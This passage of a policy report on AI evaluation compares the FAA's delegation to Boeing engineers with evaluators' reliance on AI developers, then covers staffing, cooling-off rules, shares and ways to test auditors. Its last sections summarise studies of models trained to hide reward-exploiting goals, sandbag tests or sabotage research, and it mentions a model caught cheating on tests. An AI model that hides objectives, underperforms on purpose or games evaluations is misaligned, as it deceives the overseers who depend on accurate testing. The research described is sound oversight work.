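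In June 2016, a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. An ODA member asked whether other pilots would be able to counteract it. Boeing investigated, decided that the software did not really violate any requirement, and made minor adjustments. Another ODA member asked what MCAS would do if a sensor gave a false reading, and his colleagues largely dismissed the question. The FAA heard about neither concern, and House investigators found that no rule had required the engineers to report them.

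The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

Between the two crashes, the FAA carried out its first detailed analysis of MCAS and drafted a report that found Boeing had complied with the regulations. This finding suggested that a manufacturer could follow the rules and still leave the regulator unaware of a deadly fault, so the FAA could not simply blame poor enforcement.

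### Could the FAA have caught it?

The international team thought the FAA's specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known all the details. But the office supervising Boeing had little capacity to look for problems that nobody reported. The team counted 24 engineers there, only six of them senior, overseeing 1,500 ODA members. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of its staff were new engineers with limited experience. The Inspector General counted 23 engineers and noted that they did certification work as well as oversight.

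The Inspector General had been warning about the ODA for years. In 2015 he reported that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODAs, and that its oversight often caught paperwork errors instead of concentrating on serious risks. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions wrote that the Boeing office focused on meeting the company's certification needs and devoted few resources to oversight. They also predicted that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they were right about the staffing.

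The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had the best evidence of what Boeing knew. Its investigators received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. However, Democratic staff wrote the report. They examined only Boeing's ODA, so the findings may not apply to other manufacturers. They also took much of their evidence about FAA staffing from the international team and the Inspector General, so the three accounts of that problem are not independent.

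The Special Committee was much more favourable to the FAA, calling certification rigorous and robust, though it recommended improvements. Experts consistently told it that a completely new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer, because the FAA would have given the changed parts no extra scrutiny. The committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its mandate was not to find fault. That may have helped people speak freely about how to improve the system. But the emails and test records that the House investigators later obtained are stronger evidence about MCAS than the committee's general praise for certification.

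The House investigators blamed regulatory capture. MCAS is a poor example of it, because most of the FAA's specialists did not know enough about the software to take Boeing's side. The investigators had stronger evidence from two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which senior FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

### How many engineers felt pressure?

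In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its ODA members, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Of the more than 520 members who replied, 39% had perceived "potential undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role.

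The committee did not report how many people Boeing had invited to reply. If the unit had about 1,500 members, as it did in 2019, roughly a third of them answered. People with complaints may have been more likely to take part, so 39% could be too high for the whole unit. But 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people, which would be around one member in seven even if nobody else had perceived any pressure.

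Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered employees working on a range of airliners, not just the MAX. It therefore cannot show whether pressure kept anyone quiet about MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, stressed that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure, but that is little comfort if more than a quarter were worried about using it.

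FAA staff felt pressure as well. In a survey done for the agency that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in aircraft certification believed that external pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only 1,814 of the 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation (25%) replied, so this survey too may overstate how common such views were.

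### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept the ODA but brought back parts of the DER system. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, describes the main changes. The FAA must approve each ODA member and assign safety advisers who can supervise members and talk to them directly. It may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. If this rule had applied to the MAX, FAA staff would themselves have had to examine Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reaction times. Congress also gave manufacturers' employees federal whistleblower protection.

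The rule about advisers applies only to makers of large airliners and their engine suppliers. The head of Boeing's ODA said that by August 2022 the FAA had given each of the unit's members a named contact at the agency.

The FAA was slower to fix its staffing. In February 2021 the Inspector General found only 25 engineers and technical project managers overseeing Boeing's unit. The agency then missed Congress's September 2021 deadline for reviewing its workforce. A named contact is less useful if that person has to deal with dozens of other engineers.

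The Senate Commerce Committee also heard from Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer who had been responsible for both preparing engines to pass tests and running those tests on the FAA's behalf. An engineer's two jobs could therefore conflict at GE as well as at Boeing.

Surveys suggest that conditions at Boeing later improved. The company hired Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes to survey about 1,000 ODA members in May 2022, and 71% replied. According to Aviation Week, 13.9% had perceived interference, down from 40.1% in Boeing's own 2019 survey, and the share worried about retaliation had fallen from 37.1% to 24.1%. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* puts the earlier figure for pressure at 44%. The two surveys had different organisers, and the FAA helped write questions for the second, so part of the fall may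 not reflect real progress.

Soltes said about 20% of employees at a large multinational typically fear retaliation. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called Boeing's result terrible and said no employee should fear retaliation. Dostert has the better argument, because these employees were standing in for a safety regulator, and a level of fear that is typical at an ordinary company is too high for that role.

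### What the expert panel found

Congress had also asked for an outside review of Boeing's ODA. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with people at Boeing and the FAA. It signed a non-disclosure agreement with Boeing and had to leave proprietary information out of its report. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

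The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by separating the management of its ODA from the teams that design aircraft. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and continued to report to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. When the panel asked for data on whether the reforms were working, Boeing provided none.

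Staff told the panel that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the ODA members, without consulting either. The FAA and Boeing were also both losing experienced people.

The panel and the House investigators disagreed on how much ODA members should tell the FAA. The investigators wanted them to raise any concern about a design. The panel found that the FAA's good working relationship with ODA members had led it to ask them about matters outside their formal duties, such as supplier quality, and told the agency to stop pressing them for this information. A clear limit on what the FAA can ask protects engineers from having to inform on colleagues, but it could also leave them unsure whether to mention something like the ten-second simulator test. Engineers therefore need permission to volunteer any safety information, even if the FAA may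 demand only some of it.

### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA had already taken away some of Boeing's powers. It stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of faults in production. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five, and asked for improvements, including more independence for ODA members.

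In August 2023 FAA officials overseeing Boeing asked their superiors to let the company issue the certificates again, saying that quality was improving. The Inspector General later found that the agency's data suggested the opposite, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Senior officials had not yet agreed to the request when a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The Inspector General also counted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on to the FAA. These allegations are evidence that the pressure continued, but also that some complaints were now reaching the regulator.

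The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years from 1 June 2025. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports that the agency had seen improvements in most of the areas it reviewed. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would alternate weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft.

This arrangement let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own. After eight months, the FAA had seen similar results whoever issued the certificates, and it let Boeing resume issuing them for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The comparison is better evidence than a general impression that quality has improved, but the FAA gave no figures when it announced the result, and Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching.

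It also tested production, not design. MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so a perfect factory inspection would not have caught the fault. Boeing's good results in 2025 and 2026 are a reason to trust it with finished aircraft, but they provide little evidence about whether its engineers would now warn the FAA about a dangerous new system.

### Was delegation to blame?

Delegation by itself does not seem to have been the cause, because manufacturers' engineers also did most of the certification work under the old system, and flying became much safer over those decades. The FAA can also miss problems in work it reviews itself. After batteries on two 787s caught fire in January 2013, American accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA's review had failed to catch this.

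The loss of direct contact with the FAA explains more of what happened with MCAS. Several Boeing engineers had relevant information, and some had asked the right questions, but the FAA did not hear about either. DERs might not have done better. They might also have accepted their colleagues' explanations, and House investigators found no rule requiring ODA members to pass on their doubts. But an uneasy DER would at least have had a regular contact at the FAA to call.

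The shortage of FAA staff made this worse. Routing questions through Boeing saved the agency work, but it left an already small office knowing less about the aircraft it was certifying. A larger engineering staff might have reviewed MCAS more carefully and noticed the redesign, but it would still have had trouble if Boeing described the software as a small addition to an old system.

The FAA's managers are a separate problem. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, one of the agency's own engineers warned managers before the 787 fires that the battery needed a fireproof enclosure. The managers did not act, and the FAA later required a steel box before the aircraft could fly again. A direct reporting line or a bigger staff would not have been enough, because the agency already had an expert who had warned its managers.

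The evidence suggests that the FAA could reasonably use Boeing's engineers but should not have delegated the review of a new, safety-critical system that its own specialists did not understand. It had too few staff to check the engineers' work, and its reporting system let Boeing filter what those staff heard. The 2020 law addresses the reporting problem fairly directly, but the FAA has to solve the problems of understaffing and deferential managers itself.

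### AI developers have no designees

Much of the evidence that outsiders use to judge an AI model already comes from the developer's own employees, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

These employees have less protection than Boeing's ODA members, because no government agency approves their appointment or gives them an official to call. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team does a similar job to a company DER, but Anthropic chooses and employs the team. METR read the team's draft review of the company's sabotage report because Anthropic decided to share it.

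Aviation engineers also have detailed regulations to check a design against. AI developers largely judge their models against thresholds in their own policies, so an employee who thinks a threshold is too lenient has no outside standard to appeal to. If a regulator delegated findings to developers' staff without settled rules, the staff would have to decide what counts as safe as well as whether the model meets that standard.

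Better rules would not solve everything, since the FAA's draft review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS. Similarly, an AI developer's staff could see a model behave strangely in a test but have no duty to tell anyone outside the company, because the model crossed no threshold. Even where no specific rule applies, regulators who come to rely on these employees should require them to report results that contradict an important assumption in the company's safety argument, as the ten-second simulator test did for the MAX.

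Developers should also have to report major changes they make after an outside evaluation. Boeing gave MCAS more power after the FAA had formed its view of the software, and most of the agency did not find out until an aircraft had crashed. An AI developer can likewise train a model further or alter its safeguards after evaluators finish their tests, and their findings would then describe a system the company no longer uses.

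## Can evaluators find and train experts without relying on developers?

The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers partly because it could not employ enough people who knew each aircraft as well as its designers did. If the same were true of AI, only people who had built a frontier model could judge one, and every competent evaluator would have to come from a developer.

The evidence so far does not support such a strong claim. Intermetrics found errors that could have destroyed the Space Shuttle in software that other companies had written. METR does not build frontier models, yet it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests and found faults in Anthropic's staff survey. Criticising a survey requires knowledge of sampling and question wording, which a social scientist may know more about than an AI engineer.

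Builders also tend to know one part of a system well and may miss faults in how the parts work together, as IBM and Rockwell did on the space shuttle.

But people who have worked inside a developer have a better sense of what is normal there. Like the resident inspector at Davis-Besse, an evaluator who has never watched a large training run could look at the logs of one and miss something that would alarm an engineer with that experience.

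### Skills that people can learn outside

Evaluators can learn a lot without a developer's help. Universities teach statistics, biology and experimental design, and security firms train people to break into computer systems. Evaluators can also practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can retrain these models, remove their safeguards or study their internal activity without asking permission. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that evaluators develop their tests on open models and then transfer them to closed ones.

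Three things are harder to learn without working at a developer. Few outsiders can afford a training run on the scale of a frontier model, so most have not seen how one goes wrong. They also have little experience of how a company uses its models internally before release. And some working habits are never written down, such as which warnings engineers routinely ignore.

Part of this gap is missing information, which better access would supply. For example, METR needed inside information to learn of the failures in Anthropic's scan of training tasks. The rest of the gap is judgment about where to look, which former insiders are more likely to have. An evaluator therefore needs some people with inside experience, but most of its team can come from elsewhere.

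### Where the staff could come from

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in American industries such as aviation and telecommunications, and estimated that a large jurisdiction like the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They call this a first, simplistic estimate. If it is even roughly right, evaluators will have to recruit from several places.

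| Source | What they offer | What they may lack | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former developer employees | Experience of training runs and internal practice | Distance from their old colleagues' assumptions | Shares, friendships, perhaps a wish to return |
| Academics | Statistics, experiment design, specialist science | Experience of large systems and company records | Often light, but many may want industry jobs |
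| Security testers | Practice at attacking systems and handling secrets | Knowledge of how AI models are trained and behave | Developers may be clients |
| Developer staff on secondment | Current inside knowledge | Freedom to criticise their permanent employer | Very strong |
| Recruits whom the evaluator trains | The evaluator's own methods and habits | Inside experience, at least at first | Few at first, but developers may try to hire them |

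Brundage and colleagues are especially keen for academics to work on audits. They want an accreditation programme with several tiers and special endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, and suggest extra training for graduate students and professors. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical tasks under supervision. They don't estimate how many academics would be willing to take part, but warn that without them it may be hard to build a large enough pool of disinterested auditors quickly.

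An engineer seconded from a developer could be useful from the first day. But the engineer expects to go back, and would have to criticise people who will later decide on promotions. Japan responded to this problem with a no-return rule for nuclear regulators. It is safer to have secondees teach, or explain how a type of system works, while someone else judges their company.

Training recruits in-house takes longer. IBM estimated that training someone to work on the shuttle's software took at least two years. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves. Their advice suggests that a government will have trouble judging contractors' work if it contracts out all its evaluations. They also advise private evaluators to specialise in one or two areas.

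An evaluator can at least test candidates' skills directly instead of relying on the reputation of their past employers. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, paid take-home exercises and an in-person trial of about two days.

The skills evaluators need keep changing. METR wrote in a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff Evaluation Execution*, that its time-horizon test was close to saturation, meaning that models were becoming too good for it to measure. It expected to be running a replacement over the following 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to measure models' propensities (what they tend to do, as opposed to what they can do) and how easily people can monitor them. Someone who learned only to run the old test would need retraining within a year or two. General skills such as experiment design should stay useful for longer than familiarity with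 any one benchmark.

### Salaries and shares

Evaluators can offer good salaries. METR advertised a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff Research* role, and possibly much more for exceptional people. It says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies.

The pay gap between developers and non-profit evaluators is mostly in shares. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, put wages at about £87.3 million and share awards at £168 million, or roughly £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. A few very large awards could raise these averages, and the wage figure may include bonuses, so METR may still match some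 developers on base salary, but as a non-profit it has no shares to give.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the gap more visible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued employees' stock options and restricted stock units at the offer price of $83 a share. The average for about 5,300 employees was $43.9 million each, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The company did not disclose how unevenly the awards are spread.

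The restricted stock units alone were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. None had yet met a length-of-service condition, so an employee who left for an evaluator would normally give them up. Compensating even one average employee for this loss would take many times an evaluator's usual salary budget for the post.

The listing could also help evaluators recruit. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that staff would leave once they were rich. People who no longer need a large salary could afford to work for an evaluator, and would have less reason to please a future employer. But they might still be loyal to their old colleagues, and they would probably still own Anthropic shares.

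### Does the prospect of an industry job make people lenient?

An evaluator that trains its own staff has to worry about where they will work next. Economists call the movement of people between regulators and industry the revolving door, and they have tested two explanations of its effects. One is that officials who hope for a job in industry may go easy on possible employers. The other is that they may work harder to show their expertise if those employers want it.

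deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. They followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers measured how tough each case was by the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

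SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while at the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of firms' specialisation in this defence work was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favours, as enforcement was weaker on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

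The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring. If a lawyer dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer's client, it would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They looked for indirect evidence by comparing cases with more and less media attention, which affects how freely the SEC can drop charges, and found no difference. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on the SEC inconclusive.

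The results for patent examiners are less reassuring. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Examiners who left to join law firms had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. They also granted more patents to other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might have hoped to work.

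Better applications probably don't explain why patent examiners were more lenient toward firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, and Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare the same examiner's decisions about different firms. The leniency was also greater in years when firms were hiring more. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that some were for weaker inventions.

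Credit-rating analysts show both effects. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and investment banks whose deals they rate often hire them. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so Kempf could see which analysts had been accurate.

Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than the average analyst rating similar products were 78% more likely to join a prestigious bank that underwrote such deals. The prospect of a job also seemed to make analysts work harder. When that prospect rose by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. Being generous in general did not help analysts get a job, but an analyst who rated a particular bank's deal generously was more likely to get a job at that bank.

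In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found the same kind of favour by comparing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Why the studies disagree

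The findings are easier to reconcile if we consider who benefits from a lenient decision. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC does not pay the damages, and may want to hire a lawyer who has won large cases. A law firm that files patent applications benefits immediately when an examiner approves one. An investment bank benefits from accurate analysts in general, but also from a generous rating on its own deal.

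The methods also matter. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers' average results, which could hide a favour to one defendant among many tough cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see how an examiner treated a particular firm. At the patent office, managers also approved most of the junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny.

None of these studies covers AI evaluators, whose position seems closer to that of the patent examiners. There are few frontier developers, and the company under review may also be the most attractive employer. A favourable report would directly help that company. But developers also employ people to find faults in their models, so an evaluator can impress them by finding a serious one. METR also publishes many of its judgments, which lets other experts criticise them.

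Repeating the patent study would not easily settle the question, because it used a million decisions and there are very few detailed AI evaluations by comparison.

### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. The research supports limits on leaving an auditor more than limits on joining one. The studies found favours to future employers, but in a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. The finding about law firms is limited evidence, and it does not cover people who still own shares in a company they judge.

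An evaluator could lose most of its experienced recruits if people who leave developers face a long ban on joining it. As an invented example, suppose that 60 people with experience of large training runs leave developers each year, and that six of them would like to work for an evaluator.

Without a ban, the evaluator can hire six people a year from this group, or 30 in five years. With a two-year ban, it hires none of them in the first two years. If half of those waiting settle into other work each year, only one or two of each year's six will still be available when their ban ends, so the evaluator will have hired four or five people by the end of the fifth year. If everyone waited, it would have hired 18.

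Their knowledge would also be two years old, and METR expects to replace its main test in less time than that.

A narrower rule would let the evaluator hire people at once but keep them off reviews of their former employer for two years. If the recruits came equally from four developers, the evaluator could still hire all 30, and each could work on reviews of the other three companies. This rule works less well for an evaluator that concentrates on one company. A former Anthropic engineer, for example, could not join METR's team at Anthropic until the two years were over.

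An evaluator faces the same choice about staff who leave. Kempf argues that a broad ban on industry jobs would do more to weaken analysts' incentive to develop their skills than a ban on joining companies they had recently rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods can discourage talented people from joining a regulator. An AI evaluator could ban departing staff only from joining developers whose systems or practices they had recently assessed. But if most of its staff assess every major developer, this narrow ban would be almost as restrictive as a broad one.

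The evaluator could pay people while they wait out the ban. Two years' salary at the midpoint of METR's advertised range is $700,000, more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole basic audit. A shorter ban of six months or a year would be cheaper but would do less to weaken staff's hope of a job at a developer.

What the former employee may do during the ban also matters. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, left for a law firm, he could not represent its clients before the agency for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he might still advise them behind the scenes. A former AI evaluator could similarly tell a developer which tests to expect. A ban on formal contact would not prevent that, so evaluators also need a lasting duty to keep unpublished tests confidential.

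### What to do about shares

Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. They would allow some shareholders on the team because so many experts hold shares that excluding them all might leave too few to choose from.

In January 2026, they noted that former employees of private companies could have trouble selling shares at short notice. Anthropic's staff can now sell on the stock market, but not all at once. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), officers, current and former employees, consultants, and directors other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. The company is releasing other locked-up shares in stages over about a year. Someone who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator this winter might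 be unable to sell all their shares until late 2027.

The listing also gives shareholders a more immediate interest in evaluation results. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on the next. Someone with 10,000 shares, a small holding by Anthropic's standards, would have lost $232,000 on paper. A damaging evaluation could now affect the share price on the day it came out, though an evaluation did not cause this fall.

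An evaluator who sells shares after starting work may also be trading on important information that investors do not have, which could break the law. Recruits should therefore sell before they see confidential material. Anyone who still has locked-up shares in a company should stay off reviews of that company until they have sold them.

Even careful evaluators may own a small stake in Anthropic through an index fund. Brundage and colleagues distinguish such indirect holdings from direct ones and think existing rules for auditors could serve as a model. Someone who owns a diversified fund has little financial reason to protect one company, so disclosing the holding is probably enough unless the fund is heavily invested in AI.

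### Rotation and limited roles

Evaluation staff embedded at one developer for years may befriend its employees, even if they own no shares and do not want a job there. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most, which would be too long in AI. But moving people every few months would waste what they had learned about a company's systems. An evaluator could replace part of an embedded team each year, so that someone always remembers the previous models.

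AI companies worry that auditors who rotate between rival developers will carry secrets from one to another, a problem nuclear inspectors rarely face. The evaluator might have to assign people to other work for a while between two developers, which is another reason to have a larger staff.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent developer employees work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, rather than as lead auditors, when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. For example, a former training engineer could explain an unusual log, while someone who hasn't recently worked for a developer decides how much it matters.

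The lead auditor might still become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because signatures have improved results in financial auditing. The lead would also have to understand the subject well enough to question the subcontractor. Otherwise the subcontractor, a former insider, will decide the outcome.

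This combination seems better than a blanket two-year ban on recruits from developers. Evaluators would get current expertise while keeping former insiders away from decisions about their old employers. But they would need enough other staff to make those decisions, so a very small evaluator may have to choose between leaving a post empty and accepting a conflict of interest.

### Can AI do some of the work?

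AI tools could let a small team do much more work. METR received more than 70,000 messages and files when it investigated the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. At two minutes each, one person would need over 2,300 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. A language model can sort such a collection much faster and pick out what people should read first. Models can also write test code, repeat experiments and look for contradictions between a company's policies and its records.

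Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures where they can, partly to make audits more consistent. They expect automation to lower costs, but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. They also suggest that AI could analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see, and give them a summary.

The best tools often come from the companies under review. METR already accepts free use of developers' models, and its team at Anthropic has access to the company's internal AI tools. If an evaluator depends on such a tool for half its work, the developer can disrupt that work by limiting or withdrawing access. The developer might also learn what the evaluator is investigating from the requests it sends to the tool, unless the contract bars the developer from reading them.

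A more serious problem is that the tool may share the weaknesses of the system it is checking. If Anthropic uses Claude to monitor Claude, and an evaluator uses Claude to check the monitoring, the monitor and the evaluator's check could both miss the same kind of misbehaviour. The National Research Council had the same worry about software checkers who shared a developer's tools. An AI model trying to hide its aims could also mislead the evaluator deliberately.

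Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the same material to models from different developers. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer can see the requests or switch it off. Neither precaution removes the risk entirely, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. When a model summarizes documents that only the company can read, outsiders also have to trust the model, because they cannot check the summary against the documents.

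People therefore still need to check some of what the tools reject. Suppose a model marks nearly all of 70,000 files as irrelevant, and an evaluator reads 300 of those at random without finding a mistake. By a standard statistical rule, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the model was wrong about no more than 1% of them. That could still be almost 700 files, so the evaluator also needs specialists who can guess where the most important missed files would be and search there.

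## How can outsiders tell whether an evaluator is competent?

When an evaluator reports no serious problem in an AI model, either the model is safe or the evaluator missed something, and the report would look the same in either case. How much the report should reassure outsiders depends on how often that evaluator finds the faults that exist. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious fault. If an evaluator finds 90% of such faults and raises no false alarms, a model it has cleared has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance is about 17%, only slightly lower than the 20% chance before the evaluation.

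Outsiders rarely know what share of a real model's faults an evaluator detects, because nobody has a full list of them. Researchers get around this by planting faults themselves.

### Counting planted faults

A tester can check an evaluator's competence by hiding a known set of faults in a system and counting how many the evaluator finds. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the evaluator finds 8 of 10 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so it might miss more than half of all faults or almost none. Finding 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%.

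Repeating a test on the same flaw adds less evidence than it seems to. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and mixed in eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed models. But the three audits of a model always agreed, so together they gave about as much information as 24 independent trials. The uncertainty interval for the detection rate was 80% to 99%, while 72 independent trials would have put the lower end at about 88%.

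An evaluator could also get a perfect score by reporting everything it sees. Astra reported 1,089 problems that Liu and Yang could check, and 60% of those reports failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, though 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A fair test therefore includes clean systems and counts false alarms.

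### Looking for hidden behaviour

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried the method on a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained the model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This showed that auditors can uncover an objective a model is hiding, but three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams studied the same model.

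The UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI later ran a harder game that included honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two that would score below their ability on certain tests and three that were honest. To confuse the auditors, the team gave some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

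A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to pick out the sandbaggers. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer was enough to bring out its full ability, so they caught the model they had just endorsed. They also cleared an honest model, but they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger and finished with two out of five correct. They had run out of time to try training on the task where that sandbagger was underperforming, though later analysis suggested it would have worked.

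People cannot play such a game again once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Given ten guesses, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58% using the best tool, which sent the model many varied texts to complete.

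The result also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, although the hidden behaviours were the same. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity helped on the easiest type and slightly hurt on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the agent misread it, as when a set of summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic and the agent took this for flattery. A long list of advanced tools in an evaluator's report is therefore weak evidence of skill.

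### Auditing the records

Auditors of a company spend much of their time reviewing documents, code and experimental results. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) tested whether auditors could detect sabotage in this kind of material. One researcher carried out 10 AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach the wrong conclusion. One sabotaged version left out a technique that would have made an attack on a model succeed, so the attack appeared not to work.

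The 25 auditors, of varying experience, completed 104 audits. For each audit they had 90 minutes of working time, the logged commands and file changes, two audits written by an AI model, and unlimited computing power for rerunning experiments. They identified a planted flaw precisely enough to fix it in 17% of cases. When Shenoy and colleagues compared audits of sabotaged and honest projects in pairs, the sabotaged project had drawn more suspicion 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

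False alarms would make such auditors hard to use in practice. At one level of suspicion, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If only 10 projects in 1,000 were sabotaged, auditors with this record would flag about five of them and about 307 honest projects, so only about one alarm in 60 would be real.

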